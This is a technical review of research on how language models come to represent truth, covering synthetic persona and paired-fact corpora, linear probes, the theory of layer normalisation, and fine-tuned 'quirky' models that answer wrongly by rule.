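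The probing experiment used less familiar operators. The true meaning of an operator was x + y + r₁ and the false meaning was x + y + r₂, with r₁ and r₂ drawn at random between 0 and 70 for each operator. If r₁ is 12 and r₂ is 40, then 3 op 2 is 17 under the true meaning and 45 under the false one.

Joshi and colleagues built two corpora, each with four agents and 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. An agent's p was above 0.8 for operators on which it was truthful and below 0.2 for the others. In the corpus with a truthful persona, agents A and B were truthful on every operator and C and D on none. In the other, here called the mixed corpus, each agent was truthful on a quarter of the operators, and no two agents were truthful on the same one. The averages below follow from this design if p averages 0.9 for truthful agents and 0.1 for untruthful ones.

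| | Persona corpus | Mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful agents for each operator | A and B | one of the four, depending on the operator |
| Average probability of the true answer | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Needed to predict which meaning applies | the agent | the agent and the operator |

In the persona corpus, a model has less to learn if it groups the agents, because one fact about each agent is enough to predict which meaning that agent will probably use for all 20 operators. In the mixed corpus, the model has to learn separately for each operator which agent differs from the rest.

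However, nothing in the persona corpus marks the true meanings as true. As with the two-answer table for Ada and Bo, swapping true and false gives a corpus of the same kind, with C and D as the truthful pair. Assuming that agents are usually right does not identify the truthful pair, because the agents' average reliability is one half. The model can learn that A and B calculate alike and that C and D calculate alike, but only the researchers' labels for the probe determine which pair counts as truthful.

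### A probe at the equals sign

The model was a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. Joshi and colleagues generated a line for every combination of agent, operator and pair of numbers up to 100, which comes to 320,000 lines for eight operators. They trained the model on 70% of the lines for 20,000 steps.

They then gave the model unfinished equations such as "A | 3 op 2 =" and recorded its activation at the equals sign. They used a linear probe to predict from this activation whether the model's answer would be true. The researchers fitted the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by memorising which agent was truthful on which operator. They used 5,000 examples for each half and repeated the procedure with three random splits.

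They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "truthful" predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of truthful answers that the probe finds). They report the highest test score from any layer and plot the results rather than listing them. The probes scored higher on the persona corpus for every number of operators, and their scores on the mixed corpus varied widely between runs. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates noisy results most, so it probably made the gap between the two corpora look smaller than it was.

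Class balance could have the opposite effect. If the model answers as each agent usually does, half of its answers on the persona corpus are truthful, compared with a quarter on the mixed corpus. A probe that always predicts "truthful" would then have an F1 for that class of 0.67 on the persona corpus and 0.40 on the mixed corpus. Unless the researchers balanced the probe's examples, some of the gap may come from class balance.

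### Agent cluster or truthfulness

At the equals sign, the probe predicts whether the model will answer truthfully, since the statement is still incomplete and has no truth value to detect. On the persona corpus, this depends almost entirely on the agent. The model should give the true answer after A or B and the false one after C or D unless it miscalculates. The label "will answer truthfully" is therefore nearly the same as "A or B", and the two match just as closely on the held-out operators.

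A linear probe can separate truthful from untruthful agents even if the model has not grouped them. Suppose the activation at the equals sign contains a separate direction for each agent's name, with nothing that A and B share. Four such points in a space of 128 dimensions will normally not lie in one plane, so a linear classifier can split them in any way, such as A and B from C and D, or A and C from B and D. Either probe would generalise perfectly to new operators, because the names are the same.

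An agent-only probe would also fail on the mixed corpus in much the way the researchers observed. With eight operators, let A be truthful on operators 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, C on 5 and 6, and D on 7 and 8. If the probe's fitting half consists of operators 1, 2, 3 and 5, the counts are as follows:

| Agent | Truthful operators in the fitting half | Truthful operators in the test half |
|---|---|---|
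| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The probe learns that A is the most truthful agent and D the least, but the order is reversed in the test half. Other splits give each agent one truthful operator in each half, so an agent's name does not predict truthfulness. An agent-only probe would therefore perform at chance or below it, depending on the split. This could explain both the low scores and the high variance without invoking personas.

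Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any feature by which the model could cluster the agents. In principle, the model could use disagreement, since the truthful agent on each operator of the mixed corpus is always the one who disagrees with the other three. If a model had represented disagreement along a single direction, the probe would have generalised. The low scores suggest that these models did not reliably do so, but they do not resolve the ambiguity in the persona result.

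*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this sort of ambiguity by comparing a probe's score with a "floor", the score of a decoder that receives only the surface form of the text and no activations. In Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, the floor was 0.49 and the probes on the two larger models reached 0.97, so wording alone cannot explain that transfer. On the persona corpus, a decoder that received only the agent token would score close to 100%, so a high probe score there is not evidence of anything beyond the agent's name.

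### The conflict cases that would decide it

To find out whether the model groups the agents, researchers could fit the probe on A and C and test it on B and D. A persona direction should put B on the same side as A, while a direction that separates only the names A and C would do so only by chance. With so few agents, a correct result by chance is quite likely, so a proper test would need dozens of agents in each cluster.

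Testing whether a direction tracks the agent's cluster or the truthfulness of the model's next answer requires agents who are truthful on some operators and not on others. Suppose the program adds an agent who follows the true meaning of operator 1 and the false meaning of operator 2. A direction for the agent's cluster should give roughly the same reading on both operators, since the name is the same, whereas a direction for the truthfulness of the next answer should change sign. The mixed corpus contains only agents like this and has no consistently truthful group, so the test would need a single corpus with both kinds of agent.

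Neither test concerns the truth of a statement. For that, the researchers would have to complete the equations and take the activation after the answer. Four lines are enough to show the possibilities:

| Agent | Equation | Agent cluster | Truth value | Usual answer for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 op 2 = 5 | truthful | true | yes |
| A | 3 op 2 = 1 | truthful | false | no |
| C | 3 op 2 = 5 | untruthful | true | no |
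| C | 3 op 2 = 1 | untruthful | false | yes |

A truth direction groups the two equations that end in 5, while a cluster direction groups A's equations, whatever their answers. A learned direction could also track the last column, because a model trained to predict tokens may well represent whether an answer was unexpected. Such a direction would group A's 5 with C's 1. Truth value and cluster conflict in the second and third lines. About a tenth of the corpus consists of such lines, because even A sometimes uses the false meaning, so the model would have seen similar lines in training.

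However, there may be no truth direction to find after the answer. The tokeniser has special tokens for the start and end of a sequence, which suggests that each equation was a separate training example. If so, only the end token follows the answer, whether or not the equation is true, and computing the equation's truth value would not help the model predict that token. It would help if another statement from the same source followed, particularly if no name identified the source.

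### Generalising to an unseen operator

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues examined the model's answers directly, which avoids the difficulties of interpreting a probe. They used seven agents, four operators and numbers up to 200. The program printed equations from A, B and C with all four operators, but from D, E, F and G with only the first three. In the version with a truthful persona, A and B were truthful on every operator and C on none. Of the three operators used by the other agents, D was truthful on none, E and F on some, and G on all. In the version without a persona, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap.

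Each operator manipulated digits and had a true and a false meaning, which the researchers chose to be unrelated but about equally hard to learn. One operator's true meaning was the first two digits of x + x, and its false meaning was the last digit of x + y plus the first two digits of y. For x = 37 and y = 52, the true answer is 74 and the false answer is 9 + 52 = 61. The researchers tested which answer the model gave a higher probability after "G | 37 op 52 =" when it had never seen G use the operator. They averaged the probability of each kind of answer over all such equations and repeated the experiment ten times with different assignments of the operators' meanings.

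When the corpus included a persona, the model favoured the true answer for G and the false one for D, and results for these two agents varied much less than those for E and F. Without a persona there was no clear pattern, although the model tended to answer untruthfully for G. The researchers attribute this to the agent most similar to G on the first three operators, which was untruthful on the fourth.

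This is the best evidence in the paper for clustering. The corpus doesn't determine how G would use the fourth operator, so the model must have generalized from agents who behave like G. But the rule "calculate as the most similar agent does" explains the results in both versions without any reference to truth. It would work equally well if A and B made the same mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the part of the hypothesis that says the model groups similar agents, but not the part that says it forms a general representation of truth from such a group.

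Real sources are rarely right or wrong about everything. A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulates experts with more varied knowledge, who each write text based on the parts they know of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The paper studies when a model outperforms the sources it learned from, and highlights diverse data as helpful. A similar corpus could supply the agents of mixed reliability that the arithmetic probing experiments lacked.

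### True and false answers in the last layer

Joshi and colleagues also asked how a model produces a persona's answer. It could infer the persona first and then compute one answer, or compute both answers and choose between them. They took the model trained with a persona and fitted two linear probes to its last-layer activation at the equals sign. One probe predicted the true answer and the other predicted the false answer, regardless of which one the model would give. When both answers began with the same digit, as 23 and 26 do, the probes used the activation at that digit to predict the next digit.

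Control probes had to predict the answer for a different, randomly chosen operator. The table gives accuracies on held-out equations with the fourth operator.

| Agent | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 92.66% | 47.82% | 96.38% | 24.58% |
| E | 91.88% | 45.36% | 94.73% | 25.03% |
| F | 97.84% | 45.29% | 90.78% | 24.98% |
| G | 100% | 46.33% | 79.33% | 23.91% |

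For every agent, both answers were much easier to recover than the control answers. Even for G's false answer, which had the lowest accuracy, the accuracy was about 55 percentage points above the control. Accuracy on the control answers was still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common digits, probably because some digits are much more common than others in these answers.

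Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes and stores both answers and then picks one, but there is a simpler reason to expect both in the last layer. Since p is never exactly 0 or 1, every agent occasionally uses its less common meaning. A model that predicts well must therefore give some probability to both answers, and the last layer has to carry that information to the output. The accuracies also broadly follow how often the agents use each meaning. From D to G, the false answer becomes harder to recover, and the true one is easiest to recover for G.

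This explanation is incomplete, because the model ranks the true answer first for G but second for D, so a probe that only read off the top-ranked answer would give the false answer for D. The probes recover the true answer for both agents, which suggests that the model represents the results of the two meanings somewhat separately, whichever it ranks higher. Even so, a probe on the last layer cannot establish whether the model computed both answers before selecting one. Applying the same probes to earlier layers, or changing the agent information partway through the calculation, would be more informative.

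These probes also predict digits rather than truth values. A truth probe gives the same output for true statements with different answers, whereas the probe for the true answer has to output 7 for one equation and 2 for another.

### Named agents and consistent errors

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which the arithmetic setting differs from ordinary text. Every line includes a token that names the agent, while a model trained on the web has to infer the source from the text itself. True and false answers are equally easy to compute. Truthful agents also agree on nearly every operator, and careful authors can't be expected to agree that much. The researchers add that their evidence shows only that a model can cluster truthful agents by some features, and that these features could be spurious.

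No direct replication of the arithmetic experiment seems to have appeared, but later work bears on two of these limits. The 2025 paper *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* trained models on strings from context-free grammars (sets of rewriting rules), with or without tokens that described where each string came from, then probed the models for this information at different positions in the text. Models trained without the tokens could recover it from short prompts, but models trained with them needed longer prompts. If the same holds for agents, a model that always sees the name "A" may learn to look up A's habits without learning to recognise a truthful source from a few equations.

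*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats recognizing a persona as inferring a hidden task. The persona's statements are samples from the task, so each statement in the prompt adds evidence about which persona is speaking. In a synthetic mixture of tasks, researchers can compare the model's internal estimate with the exact probability of each task given the evidence. They could not do this for the 12 pretrained models they examined, because nobody knows what probability such a model assigns to each persona before it sees any evidence.

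The assumption that truth and falsehood are equally easy to compute matters for a different reason. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and named no agents. The main measure was

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

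where the sum includes every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%. Comparing the correct solution with just one possible error would give a misleading result. If there are ten equally common errors, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, and the correct one wins easily without any preference for truth.

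When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%. When all the errors for a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. When the competing solutions were equally long, the shortfall from 50% was roughly half as large, with shares between 46.7% and 49.3%. In a variant with 60% consistent errors and 40% correct solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

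One exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a derivation. It left the correct solution with a share of 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain this result. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses no probes and withdraws three claims from its first version. Still, its main contrast applies well to the arithmetic corpora. The false meanings in those corpora are also consistent rules, so a model has little basis for favoring the true ones except that certain agents use them.

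Scattered errors would make true answers statistically distinguishable from false ones, because correct answers repeat while errors vary. Ravfogel and colleagues use a corpus with errors of this kind. They contrast their account with persona-based ones because theirs does not need individual tokens that correlate with truthfulness.

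## Models trained on paired facts that are true or false together

Every line in the arithmetic corpora named its agent and contained a single equation. Ravfogel and colleagues instead used sequences that name no source and contain two statements, either both true or both false. The best prediction for the end of the second statement therefore depends on whether the first agrees with facts the model has already learned. Small transformers trained on these sequences developed a truth direction, and the setting is simple enough to work out mathematically how a model could compute it.

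The corpus is based on what the researchers call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, the idea that true statements in ordinary text tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They also looked for this pattern in news articles. This is closely related to the persona hypothesis, since a source that is usually right produces clusters of true statements.

### What the hidden bit is worth

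Each training example is a sequence x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. With the invented facts used earlier, a sequence might be "capital of Velda, Orun, colour of brall, red", where each phrase counts as one token. A table g gives the correct attribute g(x) for every subject. For each sequence, the program draws a hidden bit T, which equals 1 with probability ρ:

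- If T = 1, both attributes are correct, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′).
- If T = 0, the program draws y and y′ independently and uniformly from all n attributes.

A model's loss on a token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to that token. A token therefore costs 1 bit at p = 0.5 and more at lower probabilities. Suppose a model has memorised g but ignores the first statement. Its best prediction gives g(x′) a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n and each other attribute a probability of (1 − ρ)/n. A model that also has access to T can give g(x′) a probability of 1 in true sequences and spread its prediction evenly in false ones. For large n, predicting y′ costs the following:

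| Sequence | Share of the corpus | Cost without T | Cost with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | log₂(1/ρ) | 0 |
| False | 1 − ρ | log₂ n + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) | log₂ n |

Averaging the savings over both kinds of sequence gives

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about T in bits. It peaks at 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and is only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the setting for most of the experiments. Most of that 0.08 bits comes from the rare false sequences, since T saves 6.64 bits on each of them but only 0.014 bits on a true one. With 512 attributes instead of infinitely many, the exact savings are 0.990 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 0.080 bits at ρ = 0.99.

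The calculation assumes that the model can infer T perfectly, and the first statement is almost enough for it to do so. A wrong attribute proves that T = 0. A correct one could occur by chance when T = 0, but at ρ = 0.99 with 512 attributes, this accounts for only about one in 50,000 correct first statements. However, a model can't recognise a correct attribute until it has learned the table, so it has to memorise the facts before it can benefit from T.

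### Storing facts and cancelling them

To see how a network could infer T, Ravfogel and colleagues analyse a stripped-down transformer with one layer. Each token has an input coordinate e and an output coordinate u, which determines its probability as the next token. Each position in the sequence also has a coordinate, p. The layer multiplies the vectors of all tokens so far by a value matrix, W, and adds the average of the results to the current token's vector. This averaging is a simple form of attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Layer normalisation then divides the vector by its length. At x′, the vector before normalisation is

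v = e(x′) + p₃ + ⅓ (We(x) + We(y) + We(x′))

apart from some terms that depend only on position. In a run with 20 subjects, 20 attributes and ρ = 0.8, training produced a value matrix with roughly this structure, where all four coefficients are positive:

We(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

We(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which the attribute y belongs. A subject raises the output coordinate of its correct attribute and lowers its own input coordinate. An attribute does the reverse, raising the input coordinate of its subject and lowering its own output coordinate. The first statement therefore contributes

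ζ(x, y) = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y)

If the statement is true, g⁻¹(y) is x and g(x) is y, so the terms cancel in pairs, while all four terms remain if it is false. The squared length of ζ is larger for a false statement than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

For example, let α₁ = α₂ = 3 and β₁ = β₂ = 6 (illustrative values, not from the experiment). Suppose the model has read either "Velda Orun brall", whose first statement is true, or "Velda Miske brall", whose first statement is false because Miske is the capital of Tarn. The next word should be "red" if the source is telling the truth.

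| Quantity at "brall" | After "Velda Orun" | After "Velda Miske" |
|---|---|---|
| Position coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Input coordinate, Velda | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Input coordinate, Tarn | 0 | 1 |
| Output coordinate, Orun | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |
| Output coordinate, Miske | 0 | −2 |
| Output coordinate, red | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the vector | √5 = 2.24 | √15 = 3.87 |
| Position coordinate after normalisation | 0.45 | 0.26 |
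| "Red" after normalisation | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "red" | 99% | 43% |

Before normalisation, "red" has a score of 2 in both columns. The false statement leaves extra terms that lengthen the vector, so dividing by the length reduces the score for "red" more than it does for the true statement. The network then multiplies the scores by the square root of the vector's dimension, about 9.1 here, and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to one. As a result, a modest difference in scores becomes a large difference in confidence.

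Theorem 1 in the paper describes this effect for any value matrix with the structure above. It concerns the gap between the normalised score of the correct attribute g(x′) and the highest score of any other token:

- After a true first statement, the gap is min(β₁, β₂) / (3‖v‖), where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector before normalisation.
- After a false first statement, the gap is 0.

The gap disappears because the false statement does not cancel its own subject's correct attribute. In the example, "Orun" and "red" each have a probability of 43%. A perfect model would give every attribute the same probability in a false sequence, so this mechanism achieves only part of the possible reduction in loss. The loss on most wrong attributes is about 8.0 bits in the example. It would be 11.8 bits if the model had remained as confident as after a true statement, and 4.3 bits if it had spread its prediction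 evenly over the 20 attributes.

### A truth direction made from length

By Theorem 2, no linear probe at the first attribute, y, can separate all true statements from false ones if the model has no layer normalisation. For example, Velda–Orun and Tarn–Miske are true, while Velda–Miske and Tarn–Orun are false. Without normalisation, each statement's vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The two true statements contain the same four parts as the two false ones, so a linear probe must give both pairs the same total score. It therefore cannot score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it. The argument holds for any value matrix, as long as attention gives fixed weights to the tokens.

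With normalisation, a linear probe succeeds whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero. The probe in the proof reads only the position coordinate. That coordinate is 1 for every statement before normalisation, so afterwards it equals 1/‖v‖ and is larger for the shorter vectors of true statements. In the symmetric case, where α₁ = α₂ = α, β₁ = β₂ = β and the position terms cancel, the lengths are

√2 for a true statement and √(2 + (α² + β²)/2) for a false one.

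The theorem also gives a margin, the distance from the probe's threshold to the nearest example:

δ = (1/(2√2)) (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²))

This constant appears to be wrong. Attention gives each of the two tokens a weight of one half, so squaring the lengths should give a factor of one quarter, which is missing from the proof. The expression under the root should be 1 + (α² + β²)/4. The correct margin is smaller but still positive, so the separation result holds.

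The proof also shows that such a direction measures the vector's length before normalisation, which depends on how well a statement agrees with the fact stored in W. The position coordinate is useful to a probe only because its value after normalisation depends on that length. It contains no information about truth before normalisation, and any other constant part of the vector would have worked as well.

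### When every training sequence is true

The entropy calculation explains why a model would benefit from inferring T, but not whether training leads to this mechanism. Theorem 3 analyzes training for a version of the model without position coordinates. Starting from W = 0, two gradient steps on predicting y followed by one step on predicting y′ produce the structure described above, apart from entries of order 1/N, where N is the number of subjects.

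The first step stores the facts, so that every subject promotes its correct attribute. The second strengthens the facts and also makes each subject lower its own input coordinate, because normalisation fixes the total length and the score of the correct attribute can grow only if something else shrinks. In the third step, what remains of the first statement interferes with predicting y′ because it promotes an attribute unrelated to x′. The gradient therefore makes the attribute y cancel its subject's contribution.

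False sequences hardly affect these three steps, because their random attributes average out. In this analysis, the network learns to cancel the contributions of true statements because they interfere with the next prediction, and it can detect false statements only because the same cancellation fails on them. The structure should therefore arise even at ρ = 1, when the corpus contains no false sequences and H₂(ρ) is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the fixed-attention model on such a corpus and found a truth direction that separated false sequences from true ones.

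The result was different when they also trained the attention weights. At ρ = 1, the model quickly learned to attend only to x′, which removes the interference without any cancellation. Information about the first statement then no longer reaches the position where the model predicts y′, and no truth direction emerges. The researchers support this explanation by computing the gradient on the attention weights. Starting from equal weights, the gradient step moves attention away from x, which promotes the wrong attribute, and towards x′.

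When the corpus contains false sequences, a model that ignores the first statement gives up the H₂(ρ) bits that T could save. This is a plausible reason why models with trained attention develop a truth direction at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, but it is not a proof. The researchers acknowledge that their gradient calculation does not explain why the direction emerges when ρ is below 1.

### Memorisation first, truth later

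The main experiments trained every model parameter, including the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). The standard model had one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward network. Its vectors had only 256 dimensions for 512 subjects and 512 attributes, so the tokens could no longer have separate coordinates. The researchers trained it on 50,000 batches of 128 sequences at ρ = 0.99 and repeated the run with five random seeds. During training, they fitted logistic regression probes to predict whether a sequence was true, using equal numbers of true and false sequences.

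Within about 1,000 batches of training, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of true sequences. It also gave g(x′) a probability close to 1 in false sequences, so it was not yet using the first statement. A linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the probability of g(x′) in false sequences began to fall. This timing suggests that the model was using the encoding, but intervening on the direction itself would provide stronger evidence.

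Parts of the trained model resembled the theory. The attention head averaged x and y approximately equally, and a subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's embedding along the axis of greatest variation. The probes separated the classes after normalisation, but before it they only matched the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. Ravfogel and colleagues write that the activations of true sequences had a larger variance than those of false ones, and they present this as agreeing with the theory. But cancellation should leave true sequences closer together, so this may be a slip in the wording.

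The probes' performance depended heavily on their position in the sequence. In a comparison of model sizes, probes at the second subject, x′, reached an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.96 for all widths from 64 to 256, but were at chance at a width of 32. At the first attribute, y, where the statement ends, the AUROC was never above 0.62. After y, a one-layer model predicts only the next subject, which the program chooses at random, so the truth of the statement doesn't help it predict. Researchers who probe only the end of a statement could therefore miss a truth signal that the model computes later.

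In four of five runs with three layers, the model instead computed the truth signal at y and then copied it to x′, while the fifth run used a different strategy. The two phases also appeared with the other numbers of layers, corpus sizes and values of ρ tested, except at ρ = 1. A higher ρ delayed the truth direction, as expected if the incentive is H₂(ρ), but the theory doesn't predict the length of the delay.

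The match with the value matrix was less consistent. When the researchers froze random embeddings and used only 32 subjects in 512 dimensions, the trained weights showed a pattern much like the one in the analysis. With trainable embeddings, the pattern partly disappeared because the embeddings could store some of the facts, and results varied more between runs. In a simplified model with trainable embeddings, the researchers found another solution with different coefficients, in which the contributions of x and y still cancel when y = g(x).

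### Sentences from CounterFact

The synthetic sequences contain no grammar, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements about things like where people were born or which languages they speak. They made statements false by replacing the attribute with another from the same relation, so a false sentence about a person's language still named a language. They then joined pairs of statements that were both true or both false, with ρ = 0.99.

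The models were closer to ordinary transformers. Each layer had two attention heads and a feed-forward network, and the width was 256. The paper gives the depth as two, five or nine layers, although it plots results for a one-layer model. The researchers trained each model from scratch on a single relation and tested five randomly chosen relations.

The models again memorised the facts first and developed a linear truth encoding later, while their predictions in false sequences became less confident. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer could separate true from false sequences almost perfectly for the relation about where people work. In the one-layer model, the probe's performance rose early, dipped and then rose again. Memorisation took about the same time in all runs, but confidence on false sequences fell at quite different speeds.

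These runs show that the effect doesn't depend on four-token sequences or on the absence of feed-forward networks. They do not show that the cancellation mechanism produced it, since the theory does not cover these components. Replacing attributes could also have introduced a new cue. In real data, some attributes are much more common than others. If the researchers drew the replacements evenly from all attributes in a relation, rare attributes would occur more often in false statements than in true ones, and the attribute alone would provide some evidence about T. This cannot happen in the synthetic corpus as long as every attribute belongs to exactly one subject.

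### Two meanings of one bit

The synthetic corpus rules out the main alternative explanation for the arithmetic results. No token names the speaker, and if every attribute belongs to one subject, no word is more common in true sequences than in false ones, so a probe that reads single words could not predict T. To infer T from the first statement, the model has to combine the subject with the attribute and compare the pair with what it has learned.

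But T determines both whether the first statement is true and whether the whole sequence comes from a reliable source. One could describe the corpus as the work of two anonymous agents, one who always tells the truth and one who picks attributes at random. Apart from accidental matches, the truth of the first statement, the reliability of its source and the truth of the next statement coincide in every sequence. They are perfectly aliased in the training corpus itself, as in the example where Ada always told the truth and Bo never did.

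A weaker correlation between the two statements would reduce the benefit of tracking T but not eliminate it. Suppose half of all statements are true and the two statements have the same truth value in 90% of pairs. For a large set of attributes, knowing the first truth value saves 1 − H₂(0.9) = 0.53 bits on y′, compared with 1 bit when the two always agree. At 75% agreement, the saving is 0.19 bits. The published experiments used only perfect correlation.

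Weakening the correlation would still not separate truth value from reliability in a sequence of two statements. At x′, the model's only evidence about the source is one statement, so its best estimate of reliability depends only on whether that statement was true. The two variables can differ only in longer sequences, for example when a source makes a false statement after several true ones.

### Random errors and repeated errors

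Another confound is that false sequences use random attributes, which makes each particular error rare. When the truth direction emerged, after 7,500 batches, each subject had appeared in training about 3,750 times. Around 3,700 of these statements gave the correct attribute. The other 37 or so were spread over 512 attributes, so any particular wrong statement had appeared about 0.07 times on average, and most had never appeared. A direction that separates familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones would therefore fit the data as well as one that separates true from false. Lowering ρ to 0.5 does not remove this confound, because each correct pair would still be about 500 times as common as any particular wrong one.

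The confound would disappear if errors repeated. A second table, h, could give every subject one fixed wrong attribute, which the program would print whenever T = 0. The incentive to infer T would be the same as before. The lowest expected loss on y′ would be zero with T and H₂(ρ) bits without it, because the model would then have to choose between g(x′) and h(x′). At ρ = 0.5, however, the two tables would be interchangeable, like the true and false meanings in the persona corpus. The cancellation mechanism would not separate them either, because a subject would promote both of its attributes and each attribute could cancel only its own half of that promotion.

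Krestnikov's experiments on mathematical problems suggest that this difference matters for trained models. The experiments used no linked pairs of statements, but one varied how predictable the errors were. The generator could produce about 17 different wrong solutions to each problem, and the corpus contained one of them. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of probability on the correct solution fell from 5 percentage points above an even split to 7 points below it when the choice of error became learnable. The correct solution still received more probability than the error in the corpus. The preference for correct answers thus depended partly on errors being hard to predict, as they are in the paired-fact corpus.

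Real misinformation lies somewhere between the two cases, since people repeat popular myths in nearly the same words but misremember facts in varied ways. Ravfogel and colleagues note that false versions of real claims have their own distributions, and that logical relations between facts further limit which errors are plausible. Their truth direction might therefore be a good model of how a network detects careless mistakes but a poor model of how it handles common misconceptions.

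### More than one relation

Both corpora are also simpler than ordinary text, where a model has to handle several relations for the same subject. In the synthetic corpus, each subject has one attribute, and each CounterFact model learned a single relation. In a richer corpus, Velda would have a capital, a currency and an official language. The model could not promote the same attribute every time it saw the token "Velda", because the right one would depend on the relation. As a natural extension, the researchers propose a corpus of this kind in which statements about different relations share one truth bit.

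*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) examines how a model could store the facts. Its theory of a single-layer transformer predicts that a subject's embedding contains a separate component for each relation, from which a linear probe can read the answer. In pretrained language models, the linear signal was considerably weaker in the input embeddings than in middle and late layers. The predictions concern stored attributes, not whether a statement is true.

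If a model stores its facts in this way, it could compare a claimed attribute with the component for the relevant relation. A mismatch about capitals might then affect the activations differently from a mismatch about languages. Under the length mechanism, every mismatch would lengthen the vector, so one direction could detect them all. Other mechanisms could produce a separate truth direction for each relation. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe on a pretrained model may find a general truth direction that combines several domain-specific ones. No published experiment seems to have trained a model from scratch on several relations with a shared truth bit, so it is unclear whether that training would produce a single direction.

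## Pretrained models fine-tuned or prompted with planted speakers, source tags and false facts

Small models trained on artificial corpora may differ a great deal from the large web-trained models in which researchers first reported truth directions. As a compromise, researchers can start from a web-trained model and plant only the variable they want to study, either by fine-tuning (training the model further on a small dataset) or by writing the variable into the prompts. They then know its value in every example, but they still don't know what the model learned from the web. For instance, they can't look up how often the web text contradicted a false claim they planted.

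### A speaker who is wrong by rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted two speakers. They took eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model learns to give the correct answer. If it contains the name Bob, the model learns to follow a rule that is often wrong. Bob places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and accepts a sum only if the result is the true one with its first digit raised by one. Since 123 + 45 is 168, the two speakers judge sums like this:

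| Statement in the prompt | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 123 + 45 = 168 | True | False |
| 123 + 45 = 268 | False | True |
| 123 + 45 = 170 | False | False |

The statements ending in 168 and 268 are conflict cases.

The researchers fitted their main probes only on prompts that contain "Alice". Because the name is the same in every fitting example, a probe can't separate "true" from "false" by recognising it, as one could in the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues. A probe could still learn either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, since the two are the same after "Alice". The researchers therefore tested the probes on the conflict cases among the "Bob" prompts, where Bob's answer differs from the correct one. An AUROC near 1 would mean that a probe follows the correct answer, and one near 0 that it follows Bob's.

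Probes from the middle layers mostly continued to follow the correct answer. Probes from later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer instead, perhaps because those layers prepare the output. The choice of layer therefore matters, but a researcher who needs the probe because the model is untrustworthy has no labels from Bob's prompts to choose with. Mallen and colleagues instead measured how far above chance the probe scored at each layer on held-out Alice prompts, and chose the earliest layer that reached 95% of the largest margin.

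In a harder test, they fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For sums, difficulty was the size of the smaller number. They scored each probe by

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling, an average AUROC of 0.87, comes from a last-layer probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, comes from a last-layer probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The table gives the results averaged over models and datasets.

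| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | |
| Difference of means | 0.69 | |
| Difference of means, divided by covariance | 0.60 | |
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 0.75 | |
| Difference of means on answer pairs | 0.72 | |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Main axis of variation between answer pairs | 0.54 | 0.36 |

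An answer pair is the same prompt run twice, once with each possible answer appended. The last two methods use only a few labels, to decide which end of the direction means "true". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. The same type of probe recovered 89% of the gap when the questions did not also become harder.

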